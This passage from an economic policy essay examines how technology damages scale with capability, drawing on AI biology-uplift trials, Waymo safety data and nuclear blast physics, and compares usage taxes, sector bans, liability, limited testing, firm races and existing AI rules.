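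Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of people with AI to succeed and 19% of those without. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

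AI seems to help much more with computer work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In a laboratory trial, where participants had to handle cells and equipment, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Both studies measure how many people could do the work, which affects the probability of an attack. If AI increased that number by 40% and changed nothing else, attacks would become about 40% more likely but no more deadly. Severity would rise only if AI helped someone make a more dangerous agent, which neither study tested. The results are therefore closer to the models in which capability raises the hazard rate, and they support neither proportional nor fixed damages. They also apply only to older AI systems. Hong and colleagues warn against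 using their estimate as a worst case, because AI models and people's skill in using them continue to improve.

### Driverless cars

Greater capability makes driverless cars safer, because a car that drives better crashes less. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its record with human drivers' over more than 270 million miles through June 2026. It reported 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026.

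These figures come from the company, but independent researchers also found a large gap. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study of about 50 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a larger reduction than for injury crashes in general, so their injury crashes were only a little over a quarter as likely to be serious as those involving human drivers. But the number of crashes also depends on how far the cars drive. If the crash rate stayed the same and they drove ten times as far, they would have about 1,850 injury crashes instead of 185, although human drivers would have had more than 10,000 over that distance.

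The closest equivalent to the disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, however, would be a hidden fault in the cars' shared software that made many of them fail at once, rather than an ordinary crash. A low crash rate over 270 million miles is weak evidence about a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. The harm per car would be roughly fixed, since better software does not make a car heavier or put more people in its way, but the total would grow with the number of cars on the road.

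People may also be able to reverse adoption quickly. In November 2026, Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides across the country after repeated incidents at construction sites led California regulators to intervene, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Adoption is unlikely to become hard to reverse while people can still drive themselves, so even large damages would be only a weak reason to delay it.

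### Nuclear weapons

The clearest relationship between capability and severity comes from physics. The distance at which a nuclear blast has a given strength is proportional to the cube root of the bomb's yield, so the area it destroys is proportional to the yield raised to the power of two thirds. The largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons, roughly 3,300 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. By this rule, its blast would reach about 15 times as far and destroy about 220 times the area.

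The size of a city also limits how much damage a larger bomb adds, because once a bomb can destroy the whole city, extra yield mostly damages the surrounding countryside. Ten bombs with a tenth of the yield would destroy about twice the area of one large bomb, as long as their blasts did not overlap. An arsenal therefore becomes more destructive mainly by adding weapons, and damage grows in proportion to their number until the attacker runs out of new targets. This calculation covers only blast. Fire, radioactive fallout and climate effects follow different rules, and the last two can harm people far from any target.

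Nuclear weapons also show that a technology can improve without becoming more destructive. As missiles became more accurate, military planners could threaten the same targets with smaller warheads. If capability is measured by accuracy, the harm from one warhead therefore fell as capability rose, but if it is measured by yield, harm grows as capability to the power of two thirds. A bigger bomb gives no physical protection against other bombs, although many strategists believe the threat of retaliation makes an attack less likely.

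The evidence indicates that blast damage from a single weapon grows more slowly than capability and eventually stops growing. For an arsenal, damage is better described as proportional to capability up to a ceiling.

### What it would take to measure the exponent

The studies of persuasion, software, biology and driving do not estimate how the size of a catastrophe grows with capability. At most, we can calculate rough exponents for smaller or partial harms.

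| Harm | Measure of capability | Rough exponent | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of opinion in one conversation | Computing power used in training | 0.06 | Everyone already agrees |
| Change of opinion in one conversation | Claims made | 0.3 | Everyone already agrees |
| Flaws that only the attacker knows about | Flaws each side can find | 0.8 at first, later negative | Total number of flaws |
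| Area destroyed by one nuclear blast | Explosive yield | 0.67 | Size of the target |

The two exponents for persuasion differ because they are based on different measures of capability, and none of the studies measured how productive the same system was in ordinary work. Measures of harm vary too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the balance between attack and defense can refer to the extent of damage, the difficulty of an attack, or whether anyone has an incentive to launch one. Two studies could therefore both find that AI favors attackers while measuring different things. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists many of the factors involved and leaves quantifying them to future research.

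Researchers also can't run an experiment on a catastrophe. They can test whether a chatbot changes opinions or whether novices can grow cells, but they have to stop well before anyone gets hurt. The relationship they find between capability and harm may not hold beyond that point. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, someone who saw only the early stages would conclude that the danger grew almost in proportion to capability, and would miss the danger's later decline.

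Even with good data, the estimate of the exponent would have to be very precise, because faster progress delays adoption in the example sector only if the exponent is above about 0.96. Doubling capability multiplies damages by 1.87 if the exponent is 0.9 and by 2 if it is 1. Someone who could measure damages only to within a factor of two would need data covering a thousandfold increase in capability to tell these two exponents apart.

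The ceiling may be easier to estimate than the exponent, because analysts can count the people within reach of a bomb or the cars that run the same software without waiting for a disaster. Even a tenfold ceiling removes most of the effect of faster progress on a stuck sector's damages, so a rough estimate of the ceiling could be more useful than a slightly better estimate of the exponent. But for an engineered epidemic, the only certain ceiling is the death of everyone, which is so high that the exponent still matters.

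## Taxes, sector bans and thresholds under each assumption

A private firm has less reason to wait than the planner, because it counts only the damages it expects to bear. Acemoglu and Lensman write γ_i for the firm's own damages per unit of capability, while δ_i is still the total per unit. The planner's adoption condition applies to the firm with γ_i in place of δ_i. Since γ_i is at most δ_i, the firm never adopts later than the planner would and usually adopts earlier.

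### Too early, and sometimes in the wrong order

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the gap with firms that bear the square root of total damages. A firm bears all of the damages if they equal output, but only half if they are four times output. The table applies this rule to their numerical example.

| Year | Planner, 2.6% growth | Firms, 2.6% growth | Planner, 3.8% growth | Firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
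| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| Full adoption | Year 43 | Year 31 | Year 59 | Year 40 |

The safest firms adopt on time because they bear all the damage. The most dangerous ones adopt more than 12 years too early in the slower case and almost 19 years too early in the faster one.

Full adoption still takes longer when the technology grows at 3.8%. According to Proposition 5, growth affects firms' adoption in the same directions as it affects the planner's, but only if each firm's own damages are at least as large as its output from the technology. Few firms would expect to lose that much from a harm that falls mainly on others.

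If the damages a firm bears are smaller than its output, faster progress makes it adopt sooner. In the sector whose total damages are three times its output, a firm that bears damages worth only half its output adopts about 27 years before the planner would at 2.6% growth, and about 46 years before at 3.8%. After a disaster, a firm that had abandoned the technology would also eventually return to it, although society would still lose from its use.

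Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. In one example, a disaster in hospitals would do harm worth twice their output, and hospitals would bear all of that harm. A disaster on social media platforms would do harm worth four times their output, and platforms would bear a quarter of it. At 2.6% growth, the planner would let hospitals adopt in year 29 and platforms in year 40. Left alone, platforms would adopt in year 18, well before hospitals.

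### A tax on using the technology

The firm's condition differs from the planner's only in the damages it counts. A yearly tax on use can make up the difference:

τ_i = μλη_i (δ_i − γ_i) Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

Here μλη_i is again the yearly hazard of getting stuck, and δ_i − γ_i is the harm to others per unit of capability. Multiplying by Q_N/(ρ − g_N) turns that harm into a present value.

In a sector where total damages are three times output and the firm bears a third of them, the initial hazard is 0.5% a year and the harm to others is twice output. At 3.8% growth, each dollar of yearly harm has a present value of $500, so the tax starts at 0.005 × 2 × 500, or five times the sector's yearly output. No firm would pay that, so at first the tax works as a ban.

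As long as no disaster happens, the tax changes at the yearly rate

g_N − λ(1 − μ).

Growth raises the tax because the potential harm grows, and learning lowers it because a disaster comes to seem less likely. Since μ approaches zero, the tax eventually fades only if λ exceeds g_N. With g_N at 3.8%, the tax fades if λ is 5%. If λ is 3%, it keeps growing, by 1.4% a year at first and by about 0.8% a year in the long run.

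A growing tax only delays adoption of the technology, because output grows faster than the tax. In the 3% case, the sector adopts in about year 58, and by year 60 the tax has fallen from three times the sector's output to about 60% of it. In the 5% case, the sector adopts in year 48, when the tax is about 55% of its output.

### Why the tax fades if damages are fixed

Acemoglu and Lensman do not derive a tax for fixed damages, but one follows from the model in Acemoglu and Lensman's appendix. Write Δ_i for the total yearly harm and Γ_i for the firm's part. If a regulator makes firms that can leave after a disaster stay away for T̄ years, as the planner would, the right tax before a disaster is

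μλη_i (Δ_i − Γ_i)(1 − e^(−ρT̄))/ρ.

The last factor adds up a constant yearly harm over T̄ years, so it cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 25. As the belief μ falls toward zero, the tax must fall with it, however slowly people learn. The next table compares the taxes at 3.8% growth for a sector whose total damages start at 3, of which the firm bears 1. All amounts are multiples of the sector's initial yearly output.

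| Year | Proportional, λ = 5% | Proportional, λ = 3% | Fixed, λ = 5% | Fixed, λ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |

With fixed damages, the tax ends completely in about year 45, when a stuck sector is no longer worse off than a free one.

The proportional tax is also far more sensitive to the discount rate. With λ at 5%, raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% would cut the initial tax from 5 to 0.83 if damages are proportional, but only from 0.21 to 0.18 if they are fixed. A government that assumed proportional damages would have to justify a sixfold difference in the tax based on one percentage point in the discount rate.

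### One tax for every sector, or a ban on some

A separate tax for each sector requires detailed knowledge of who would suffer which damages. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's Proposition 8, a single tax can do as well if firms in more dangerous sectors also bear larger damages themselves. The sectors then adopt the technology in the right order, and the tax only has to correct the timing.

The regulator sets the single tax to suit the sector that should be adopting at that moment. In year 30 of the slower case, with firms bearing the square root of the damages, that sector has damages of 2.16 times output and bears 1.47 times output itself, so the tax is about 6.5% of output. A sector with damages of 4 times output does enough harm to others to justify a 19% tax, but it does not adopt even at the lower rate, because the damages it would bear itself also deter it.

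No single tax can make hospitals adopt before platforms. Firms facing the same tax adopt in order of their own damages, so a tax that delays platforms until year 40 would delay hospitals even longer. If the order is exactly reversed across the whole economy, the best single tax stops every sector from adopting until a certain date and then lets them all adopt. With average damages of three times output, that date is year 35 at 2.6% growth and year 48 at 3.8%.

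Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a "regulatory sandbox" (elsewhere, the term usually means a small supervised trial). Sectors with total damages below a limit may choose whether to use the technology, and the regulator bars the rest from using it until a set date. They prove (Proposition 9) that if every firm bears less than the total damages, some policy of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone. Without a ban, the first firm to adopt in the sectors above the limit would do so too early, so delaying it slightly helps. A long enough ban does harm because it keeps out sectors that have become safe enough.

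In the hospital example, a ban on platforms until year 40 gives exactly the planner's result. How this date should respond to faster progress depends on the form of the damages.

| Damages from platforms, starting at four times output | Ban ends, 2.6% growth | Ban ends, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Year 40 | Year 54 |
| Fixed | Year 19 | Year 9 |

A regulator who learns that the technology is improving at the faster rate should therefore extend the ban by 14 years under one assumption and shorten it by 10 years under the other.

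### Firms that know more, or hope for more

These taxes and bans assume that everyone shares the same belief about the danger, but a developer may know things that the regulator does not. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) derives the policy that gives the best guarantee when the regulator can't tell what the firm will learn, or how fast. The policy combines a fixed fee for taking part with a cap below which the firm pays nothing extra, as with the speed limits in their later paper. It therefore does not distort the firm's response to bad news.

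A tax on each further step of research can leave society with an arbitrarily large loss in the worst case, but only if harm keeps growing as research advances. A ceiling on harm would also limit the loss from a badly designed tax. That worst case arises when the firm learns nothing at first, and then each step without bad news makes it just hopeful enough to take another, although a regulator with the same information would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and consider it natural for rare and extreme harms such as an engineered pandemic.

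Developers may also disagree with the regulator about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and show why making them pay for any harm is not enough in that case. Suppose society sees a 10% chance that a product will do $100 million of damage, and the developer sees a 2% chance. The developer expects to pay $2 million, so it releases the product for a profit of $5 million, although society expects to lose $10 million.

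A charge based on the regulator's own estimate could stop that release, but it would not lead to the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects more benefit from a test because it thinks the product will probably pass. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know the developer's true beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a limited test before deciding whether to approve a product. Suppose a test on 10% of the population would certainly reveal any harm, and the chance of finding it in a smaller test is proportional to the square root of the test's size. If the value of the information, per person in the population, is a tenth of the expected loss per person tested, the best test covers 2.5% of the population. A developer who believes this ratio is 0.15 would choose 5.6%. The regulator can cap the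 test at 2.5% without knowing what the developer believes, then use the results to approve or withdraw the product.

Guerreiro and colleagues reached a weaker conclusion in their 2023 version. They found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. If the first release can't be undone, the 2026 model reduces to allowing products with an expected net benefit and forbidding the others.

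Developers sometimes choose such tests themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. But in the paper's model, an unregulated developer tests on more people than society would want and releases some products that society would withdraw.

### Liability and the option of improving a harmful technology

Gans (2024) views liability more favorably in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. In his model, scientists choose which of two competing versions of a technology to improve, and either version may prove harmful. Harm does not grow with quality, so this is a model of fixed damages.

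Suppose each advance adds $10 million to a sector's yearly output, and one version of the sector's technology is known to do a fixed $15 million of harm a year. Using that version leaves society $5 million a year worse off after one advance but $5 million a year better off after two. Society may therefore do best to put more research into the harmful version, a choice Gans calls doubling down.

Gans compares four policies and finds that a ban on research does worst, because it prevents the second advance while firms go on using the version that does more harm than good. A ban on use is better. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because under the tax firms stop using the technology after one advance but would return to it after two. Liability does at least as well as the tax, because Gans assumes that the government can tax only proven harms, while the prospect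 of liability also makes firms consider the possible harm from the untested version.

The ranking depends on the size and form of the damages. If the harm were fixed at more than $20 million, the output from two advances would not cover it, and the case for bans would be stronger. If the harm were instead 1.5 times output, society would lose $5 million after one advance and $10 million after two. Improving the harmful version would increase the loss, so the argument for developing it further disappears. Gans notes that when damages scale with quality, whether a version is worth using no longer depends on how advanced it is.

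Liability is also limited because a firm can't pay more than it has. In Gans's example, a firm with output of $10 million could not pay for $15 million of harm. If a firm can lose at most its output, it never faces what Acemoglu and Lensman call large damages, however much harm it does. Limited liability can therefore make firms adopt sooner when progress is faster, even when society needs them to wait longer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, if total damages were three times output, raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% would move adoption by a firm with limited liability from about year 18 to about year 9, while the planner's adoption would move from year 35 to year 48.

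Insurance could make more money available for victims, but Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from their corporate policies.

### Two firms in a race

Firms have a reason for restraint even without regulation if a disaster would ruin them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety improves at its own steady pace. If the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety allows, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits forever. They can race at full speed or develop slowly enough to stay within that limit.

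Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 6% and lowers its rival's by 4%, and that safety advances at half that speed. Profits then grow by 2% a year if both firms race and by 1% if both keep pace with safety. For simplicity, assume the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

If the hazard is below 1% a year, lasting restraint is impossible, because the extra growth is worth the risk to each firm. Above 3%, restraint is possible and constant racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm would rather slow down to the pace of safety, even if that means giving up three percentage points of profit growth. Between 1% and 3%, either restraint or racing can last. Both firms would be better off with restraint, but neither can achieve it alone.

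The 1% and 3% limits are the model's (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, and α and β are the effects of a firm's progress on its own profits and its rival's. If full speed doubled but safety did not improve any faster, the limits would rise to 3% and 9%, and firms would race at hazards that would previously have deterred them. Market pressure can push firms to take more risk as progress speeds up, even though they would lose everything in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh leave out harm to the rest of society, and note that restraint would be easier if firms took that harm into account.

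Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the same example, with profits discounted at 5% a year and a hazard of 2%, restraint can last if each firm's progress becomes visible within about 16 years. At a hazard of 1.2%, progress must become visible within about two and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased systems could shorten the delay. But if the hazard is below its lower limit, even complete openness would not stop the race.

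### What existing rules assume

Few existing rules follow either assumption exactly. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, such as operating critical infrastructure or managing workers. Acemoglu and Lensman considered their results a foundation for the approach in the Act's 2021 proposal, because it treats sectors differently according to their potential for harm. But a system's class depends on its intended use, so a weak recruitment tool and a far more capable one can be subject to the same requirements, which fits fixed damages better than proportional ones.

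The Act has a separate test for general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the European Commission can change. This assumes that the danger jumps at one point and then stays level, because a model trained with a hundred times that much computation falls into the same category. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of capability, since equally capable models can fall below the threshold as developers learn to train them more efficiently.

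OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have set their own thresholds in published frameworks, which call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite these frameworks as evidence that many leading labs want more time for safety measures. A series of thresholds is closer to the assumption that danger grows with capability, and faster progress triggers each one sooner. But a threshold based only on present ability treats two equally capable technologies alike, while in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner facing large proportional damages is stricter with the one she expects to improve faster.

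According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the United States has relied more on liability and on enforcing existing laws after harm occurs. They think this approach works well when developers understand the risks better than regulators do, while Europe's tests and bans work well when the two disagree about the risks. This is their interpretation of the policies and doesn't show what legislators believed.

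Nuclear liability rules can include a fixed amount. Under the 2004 protocol to the Paris Convention, in force since 2022, countries must make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for at least €700 million per accident. They may set a higher limit or no limit, and may set a lower one for low-risk sites. Otherwise the minimum is the same for small and large reactors, even if an accident at a large one could release much more radioactive material.

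If a technology's damages are proportional, a fixed liability cap covers a smaller share of them as the technology improves. In the earlier example, the sector's damages start at three times its output. If the law capped the firm's liability at that initial yearly amount, the firm would pay for all the harm at first, but only half of it once capability had doubled. It would adopt as early as if the damages were fixed, which is 19 years before the planner would at 2.6% growth and 41 years before at 3.8%.
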